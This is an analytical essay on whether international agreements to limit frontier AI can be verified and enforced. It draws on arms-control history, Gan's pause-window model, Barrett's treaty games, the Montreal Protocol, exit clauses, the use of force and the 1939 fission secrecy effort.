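Chemical weapons inspectors are better at counting what a government declares than at finding what it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the following year inspectors were questioning its declaration, yet in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. In September 2017 the convention's enforcement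 body confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks. Six months later a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia.

This record is still much better than the biological convention's. The inspectors noticed within about a year that something was wrong in Syria, and a few undeclared kilograms cannot do as much harm as thousands of tonnes could. But a system that finds most violations is adequate only if the world can survive the violations it misses.

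Biology is harder to inspect, because small samples can grow into large stocks and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers. From 1995, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

### When inspection exposes a state to attack

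Inspectors who visit a military base to look for forbidden weapons will also see its defences and its other forces. Coe and Vaynman think this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. The inspecting government needs enough access to detect cheating, but if it learns too much, it may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If it must see 12 of a state's 20 bases to be confident that the state is complying, but could plan a successful attack after seeing eight, no inspection scheme would satisfy both governments.

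The severity of the problem depends on what inspectors have to look at. A ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium involves a few large plants that work slowly, while a ban on turning these materials into weapons could require searches of many military bases. The problem is also milder where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports most of what inspectors might learn.

Coe and Vaynman test this argument on three arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. For the same reason, most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower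 could monitor from outside.

The third case is Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War of 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but in 2002 American intelligence concluded, based almost entirely on presumption, that they were continuing. The United States invaded the next year. Iraq is an imperfect test of the theory because its government had deceived inspectors before and meant to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. More access might therefore not have reassured the United States.

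AI data centres would be easier to inspect than military bases in some ways, because they are large and, in the United States, mostly private. But they contain AI models that a rival would like to copy, and a list of their locations would help a state plan the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed violations and nothing else, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however quickly a cheating state could arm. It therefore makes sense to look for methods that can show whether a state is complying without revealing its secrets.

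### Ways of checking an AI agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide AI verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that already exist. Researchers have proposed many methods, most of which help with only one or two of these tasks:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
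|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who has each chip and where it should be | Feasible for new chips, slower for existing ones |
| Data centre inspection | That the declared chips are there | Possible now, but takes many inspectors |
| Devices attached to chips, such as network taps and power meters | Whether the chips' activity matches what the owner declared | Needs research and trials |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip has been doing, or roughly where it is | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
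| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that insiders know about | Possible now, but depends on who comes forward |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and large undeclared sites | In use now, but hard for other states to check |

A register would track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. This is 78 per cent, well short of the 98.5 per cent that Plan A's supporters hope inspectors could reach. Governments, however, would have much better information than Epoch AI. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always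 reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, finding existing chips will be the first task to become unmanageable.

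Inspectors could start work in known data centres almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

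Counting chips does not show what they are computing. To check this, inspectors could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

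A more ambitious idea is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. It would check the chip's work against the declared work and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

Rivals would also have to trust a device that one of them might have designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the rivals design it together, or that the device contain a processor made by each side and lock if their outputs differ. An international body would watch production and examine a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in every 1,000, and 1,000 devices were faulty, it would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of the faulty ones.

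The Soviet case suggests that people may matter as much as equipment in detecting cheating, although Pasechnik came forward only after 17 years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as the methods closest to being ready for use. But the value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible, and a government that cheats may also punish informants.

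Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The methods that rely on hardware still need substantial research. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the methods they describe need years of development, though they add that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. However, more access also reveals more secrets.

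Governments could test some verification methods before they negotiate any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying them on chips that American companies have sold abroad. Officials could inspect data centres by video, or ask a buyer at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. These checks would strengthen export controls immediately and show which methods might work for a treaty.

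Baker and colleagues note that even perfect verification would show only that a state was keeping the rules, not that the rules were strict enough.

### How a pause runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, Gan estimates how long members would have to catch a cheat. He models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning. If the leader halts and the follower carries on, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

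A simpler example shows why. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, gains 3 points a month from its own research, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning. In the first month it gains 13 points, and at that rate it would catch up in under eight months. But by the time the gap has shrunk to 20 points, it gains only 5 a month, so catching up takes about 14 months in all.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's model both keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with and catches up faster. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

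A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Gan values the result for each country at 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race. These values include the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. By the same calculation as before, a country will be deterred from cheating if it expects at least a 32 per cent chance of discovery within the window. But each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

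| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Monthly chance of discovery needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1 per cent | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 per cent | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4 per cent | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2 per cent | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5 per cent | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less to each country than the payoff of 1 it would get from racing. The pause breaks even at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. Until then, cooperation is what Gan calls supportable, meaning that each country gains at least as much from the pause as it pays for the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

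If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause Gan assumes. A breakout after that could not catch up before the pause ended anyway. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never supportable, because it would need a window of almost 14 months at the start.

Other changes to the assumptions matter nearly as much:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
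|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Countries that are nearly equal are worse off because the follower relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could begin a pause.

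### What drives the dates

These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, while the cost of monitoring and the values that countries place on survival and control are invented. Gan, the paper's only author, used the AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, though he says he checked all the output.

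The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a breakout is decisive as soon as the follower overtakes the leader. In his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, so the breakout would not be decisive if all that mattered was who reached that level first.

Whether cooperation can be sustained also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. In the main example, Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe from a race and 10 per cent from a successful pause. When he uses his simulation's own figures of 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a full pause, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from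 breaking out.

Deterring cheating is also easier than stopping it. On Gan's figures, the 32 per cent chance of discovery means a government should expect to lose by cheating, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either would be willing to pay for.

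The prediction that the window will shrink is more robust than any specific date, as long as computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow or stop the shrinkage. This matters for Plan A, whose second pause would last five years. Gan suggests that a long agreement could instead require faster detection every year. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breakout would be fast enough on the first day of his pause but too slow a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

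### Resuming at once

Verification can make an agreement stable even between governments that do not trust each other, because each can resume its own programme if it finds the other cheating. In Gan's main example, a country whose cheating is discovered in time gets a payoff of 1, no more than it would have had without an agreement. The other country also gets 1 if it resumes, but only 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to resume is believable. A government that can rely on discovering cheating in time risks much less by pausing under an agreement than by pausing alone.

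But resuming takes time. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START treaty, which treated gathering information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as separate problems. Even if inspectors discover a breakout within days, their government may spend weeks deciding whether the evidence is good enough. A country that has kept its chips and research teams together can restart quickly, but it could also use them for a breakout of its own. If both sides stay ready in this way, each will have less warning of the other's breakout.

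Scher and colleagues consider the objection that, as long as AI chips exist, a state that decided to ignore their draft treaty might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that state might need a decade or more. Their draft lets members keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

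If the window is only a few weeks, a promise to resume gives little protection. A country that has paused cannot rebuild its position in that time, and the cheat may already have used its new AI to disable the others' data centres. Resuming would also restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that thinks such a race would probably kill everyone has little reason to join it, so it needs another penalty it would be willing to carry out.

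## Whether holdouts can be brought in and members kept in

A treaty needs believable penalties for holdouts and members that leave, as well as for members that cheat. No state has to join a treaty, and most treaties let a member leave by giving notice. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a state has nothing left to comply with once it has withdrawn. If leaving carries no penalty, a government that wants to break the rules can leave first.

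### A treaty game with ten states

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) uses a simple game to work out how many states will join a treaty when nobody can force them to. Suppose ten identical states can each pay 1 towards a shared benefit, and each payment is worth 0.3 to every state, including the one that makes it. A state that pays alone loses 0.7, so without a treaty nobody pays and everyone gets 0. If all ten pay, each receives 3, for a net gain of 2.

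Now let each state decide whether to join a treaty whose members do whatever is best for them as a group:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | The three don't pay, as each would lose 0.1, but a fourth state can make paying worthwhile by joining |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Nobody joins or leaves |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A member leaves and gets 1.2 |
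| 10 | 2 | – | A member leaves and gets 2.7 |

Only the treaty with four members lasts. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing, and the state that left would lose its 0.2. A fifth state would not join, because it gets 1.2 outside and would get 0.5 inside. The ten states together end up with 8, when they could have had 20.

Barrett finds that fewer states join the treaty as the benefit from each payment grows. If each payment were worth only 0.11 to every state, all ten would join, but each would gain just 0.1. If it were worth 0.6, only two would join, although full membership would have given everyone 5. When the benefit is large, a few members will keep paying regardless of what the others do, so the others can safely stay out. Barrett proves that, in this kind of game, some 200 states can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

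The game suits dangers that build up with each state's contribution, such as those from emissions. Where any one state can undo the others' restraint, the situation may be an assurance game instead. If the ten got 3 each only when all of them held back, a member that left would lose 2, so all ten would stay without any penalty, unless one expected to gain more than that by going ahead alone.

### Minimum participation clauses

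Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. Suppose the ten states set that number at ten. If any of them refuses, everyone gets 0, so each would rather join and get 2.

When nine countries ratify and the tenth refuses, the nine get nothing if they stick to the clause but 1.7 each if they drop it and contribute anyway. The holdout can therefore expect them to drop it, which would give the holdout 2.7. Barrett argues that governments can always renegotiate, so a threat works only if they would still want to carry it out when the time came. A clause that requires only four members passes this test, because three members would do better to stop contributing.

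A penalty on outsiders can achieve more. A member that leaves a treaty of five or more saves its payment of 1 but loses the 0.3 it got back from that payment, so it gains 0.7 overall. Any penalty above 0.7 therefore makes staying the better choice, and all ten will remain.

If the penalty is lost trade with the members, however, its size depends on how many states have joined. If each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1, three members can impose a penalty of only 0.3, while eight can impose 0.8. A minimum participation clause set at eight solves this problem because no state has to contribute or give up trade until eight have ratified, and from then on the other two do better by joining.

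Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this idea in a laboratory. Players voted on whether to make trade conditional on contributing to a public good. When a single vote was enough, groups tried this more often, but more of their attempts failed. When the rule required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, groups tried less often, succeeded more often and earned more overall. A few enthusiastic states may therefore do worse if they start penalising everyone else than if they make an offer conditional on enough others joining.

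### How the Montreal Protocol reached every state

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a treaty can bring in every holdout. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

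Under its minimum participation clause, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's controlled gases. It took effect in 1989. Members then stopped buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. Members threatened to refuse goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but Barrett notes that they never had to carry out this threat.

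Sanctions usually hurt the states that impose them, so threats to impose them are hard to believe. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade sanctions was credible because of leakage. If only members gave up CFCs, production would move to countries outside the treaty, and members would lose business without saving much ozone. They therefore had a selfish reason to cut off trade with outsiders.

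Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, and China and India wanted refrigerators for hundreds of millions of homes. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. These countries also got about ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Barrett thinks the payments made it fair to threaten countries that had little interest of their own in protecting the ozone layer. But he adds that they shifted the enforcement problem more than they solved it, because somebody now had to make sure the rich countries kept paying.

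The treaty also survived the near-defection of Russia, which said in the mid-1990s that it could not meet its deadline. The other members hinted that they would restrict Russia's trade, and Barrett reports that the hint worked. Foreign donors also helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories. The last countries ratified the treaty in 2009, 22 years after the negotiations.

### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

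Somebody cheated on the Montreal Protocol even though every state had joined it. In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Differences between measuring stations suggested that the source was in East Asia.

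Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 an international team used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and raided illegal factories. By 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

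As far as anyone knows, private companies were responsible, and the government gained nothing by protecting them. This was more a failure by China to police its own industry than deliberate cheating. The scientists could also detect the gas without permission because it drifted across the border to their instruments, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in a neighbouring country's air.

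The discovery still took about six years. The delay did little lasting harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades, and the extra gas probably set that recovery back by only about a year. If a secret AI project needed 12 months to become decisive, inspectors this slow would find it about five years too late.

### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows that near-universal membership can mean little without penalties. Each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gases and faces no penalty for missing it. New targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 members had submitted one by September (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

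The Paris Agreement relies on governments publishing their pledges and reviewing one another's progress. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an experiment on this approach, in which players agreed on a common goal, announced pledges and then decided how much to pay. According to Barrett (2016), review led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to pay more. He concludes that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and that negotiators keep giving it tasks that depend on enforcement.

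Climate negotiators could not easily have copied Montreal's trade restrictions. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and customs officers cannot work out how much for every product. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed avoiding this calculation with a tariff on imports from any country outside a "climate club". Barrett and Dannenberg object that he assumes outsiders will agree in advance not to retaliate, and that outsiders would have little reason to keep that promise.

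The Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own target, and it may still do some good because cuts in emissions add up. But if each state chose its own limit on AI training, the least cautious one would set the level of risk for everybody.

### What AI and weapons have in common with CFCs

Montreal's success depended on several conditions, and AI meets more of them than weapons do:

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
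|---|---|---|---|---|
| An acceptable substitute | Yes, for nearly all uses | Existing AI for many uses, but not for military dominance | An ally's protection, for some states | Other weapons, for most purposes |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, for advanced chips | Yes, for bomb materials | No |
| Goods that members can withhold | CFCs and products containing them | Chips, chip-making machines and rented computing power | Nuclear fuel and equipment | Very little |
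| Lost business for members if outsiders carry on | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Leakage could make a threat to withhold chips believable. If members limited training at home, investors and researchers would have a reason to move to countries without limits, and members would want to stop that. Members could also close their markets to AI services from developers that ignored the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg give the precedent of the treaty on oil pollution from ships, which spread partly because coastal states had an incentive to close their ports to tankers that did not meet its standard.

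But a limit on training could also reduce demand for chips in member countries, which would give chipmakers more reason to sell to outsiders. Governments might have to compensate these companies as well as the poorer states.

A bigger problem is that superintelligence has no good substitute. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell the chemicals that replaced them. American officials had also calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. AI companies could keep selling their existing models, but a government that wants superintelligence for the power it would bring will not accept those models instead. The penalty needed to deter such a government would have to be far higher than lost trade in one industry.

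The largest holdouts could also retaliate. China could answer a ban on chips by withholding rare earths, whereas a small country that depended on imported chips would have little to bargain with. Trade penalties are therefore most useful after the United States and China have both joined, and much less likely to bring in either of them.

### Leaving lawfully

Even a state that has joined can change its mind. Most arms treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the member judges this for itself. Notice periods vary:

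| Treaty | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not accept that its withdrawal was valid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Six months | The United States in 2019, citing Russian cheating |
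| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Six months | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland in 2025–26 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States in 2020 and again in 2026 |

The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, show how a holdout can lead members to leave. Russia never joined, and it laid large numbers of mines after invading Ukraine in 2022. Five of its neighbours then decided they could no longer do without mines and withdrew. None of them violated the treaty, and each gave the required notice.

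Leaving out an exit clause does not necessarily make a treaty hold its members any better. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can still leave if everyone consents, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. It can also appeal to a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, though the conditions are strict. Finke thinks that, for an AI agreement, those conditions might be met if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

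### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired without either country withdrawing. It came into force in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with inspections. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty does not mention suspension, but said it would respect the limits.

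In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits. President Trump called for a new and better treaty, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. That promise may hold for a while because building warheads is expensive, but no inspector can check it.

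Trump had long wanted any new treaty to include China. In 1972, China had so few warheads that the superpowers could ignore it. It now has more than 600, and it refuses to negotiate limits while the United States and Russia have several thousand each. An agreement between the two leading powers can evidently last for decades and still break down as a third catches up. In AI, where the followers are months or a few years behind, such an agreement could break down much sooner.

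### How an AI agreement might handle exit

An exit clause can make a treaty safer. Finke argues that governments' views on AI will probably change faster than their views in most other fields, and that a state is more likely to break an agreement if it feels trapped. If it can leave openly instead, the other members at least have warning.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A member could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, and members would want to react before an outsider finished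 one. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

An agreement with a fixed term becomes weaker as its end approaches. Companies that expect it to lapse will prepare to race again, and the threat of losing future cooperation deters defection less when little of it is left.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and makes leaving much harder. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, under supervision. After leaving, it would still face force if it tried to build superintelligence.

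Finke's clause protects members from an outsider that is catching up, while Scher and colleagues want to protect everyone from a member that leaves. Four months' notice looks short for the second purpose. In Gan's example of a pause, the follower needs 5.7 months to catch up after two years, so the others would have less than ten months even if the departing state waited until its notice expired. But a great power might never sign a treaty that required it to surrender its chips before leaving. If it did sign and later wanted to leave, it could keep the chips, and the remaining members would have to decide what they were willing to do about it.

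### From sanctions to force

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that a powerful nation or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to preemptively attack a state that went ahead with a potentially catastrophic technology without adequate controls. He considered such a state more dangerous to the world than one that fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. The attack should use no more force than necessary, and the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom would bear little blame. He also wanted public debate well in advance, because democracies find it hard to act against a danger nobody has yet seen.

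Scher and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. Members would normally begin with trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues want these rules in writing because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

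The proposal relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend this to a research project that might become dangerous in a year or two. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

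A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members could therefore agree not to describe a strike on a holdout as aggression, but the holdout and its allies could still do so. The Security Council could authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

The promise not to retaliate has the same flaw as the one in Nordhaus's climate club. A government whose data centres have just been bombed will respond according to its interests and its public's anger, whatever it promised. The draft also gives the United States and China a veto over every finding that a member has broken the rules, so neither could be condemned without its own consent, and the formal penalties would apply mainly to other countries.

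### Starting the war the treaty was meant to prevent

Force has a mixed record even against states without nuclear weapons. An attack can delay a nuclear programme but leave the attackers knowing less about it. Historians who have studied Iraqi sources argue that the attack on Osirak led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran destroyed much of its equipment, but inspectors then lost track of its enriched uranium.

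Striking a nuclear power is much riskier because it could start a nuclear war. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a strike would cut this to 4 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike removes six percentage points of one risk and adds five of the other, so anyone who accepts these figures and thinks extinction is worse than nuclear war should favour it. If the project's actual risk is only 0.5 per cent, a strike that cuts it by the same proportion removes only 0.3 points and still adds five. That strike would be justified only if extinction were more than about 17 times as bad as the war.

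Governments are likely to disagree about these figures. A state that is building the technology presumably believes the lower one, and will see the strike as an unprovoked attack. The threat of a strike can deter a weak holdout, but a stronger one could respond by burying its data centres or acquiring nuclear weapons as soon as it learns that other states have claimed a right to bomb it.

Scher and colleagues mention a penalty that would not require bombing, in which a state that left the agreement would lose its AI chips. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large groups of chips, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. This is probably the most promising way to keep a great power in, because the punishment would be quick and would do little harm to the punisher. But each country would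 have to run much of its economy on machines that its rival could turn off, and in a crisis over Taiwan either might be tempted to disable the other's chips first.

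## Whether research can be restricted worldwide

Although states that leave an AI agreement can lose their chips, nobody can take back an idea that scientists have already read. Some dangerous research needs only a few people and ordinary equipment, so inspectors have little to look for, and copying its results takes almost no effort. When a scientist publishes a forbidden result, every capable state gets it at once, whereas a state that breaks a weapons ban gets a weapon only for itself.

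### The fission papers of 1939

In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those neutrons might split further atoms and make a bomb possible. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructs Szilard's attempt to keep the next discoveries from Nazi Germany.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie that scientists might have to withhold such results, and that he would send a cable if his American colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. Joliot-Curie received no cable, and in March he and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The experiment was difficult, and only the physicists at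 Columbia were doing anything similar.

The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to science, but he accepted the majority's decision to hold the group's papers back. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted anyone could keep important results from military experts.

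The French called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and decided to publish. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of American physics. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the main result. This looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, since some of these reasons would have disappeared if the French had trusted the others to wait.

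On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists wrote to two government departments about it, and a British physicist warned his own government. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Publication made these programmes start sooner, though it is hard to say by how much, because German chemists had discovered fission and their colleagues could have counted the neutrons themselves.

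### How secrecy came later

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. In the spring of 1940 Columbia persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

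That June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing its connection with bombs. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists decided which papers were harmless. Within a few weeks, and without government help, they had stopped American journals from publishing sensitive papers on fission.

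Breit's system worked partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal. It also required much less of scientists than a ban on dangerous research would, since a ban would have to stop the work on both sides of a race. Under Breit's system, scientists kept working and shared their results with trusted colleagues, and their secrecy helped one side win.

Secrecy can also alert rivals to the research it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed that the research had been made secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

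The physicists also could not undo what they had already published. In *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today), Wellerstein (2012) describes nine young physicists in Philadelphia who prepared a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. He writes that none of them was an expert on the topics they presented in their seminars. They relied on the large amount of fission research published before the war.

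### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot-Curie's group did not want to help Hitler, but it considered much the same risks as Szilard and came to a different conclusion. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that even when everyone means well, a harmful project is too likely to go ahead if any one group can carry it out alone, because the most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone, as with solar geoengineering.

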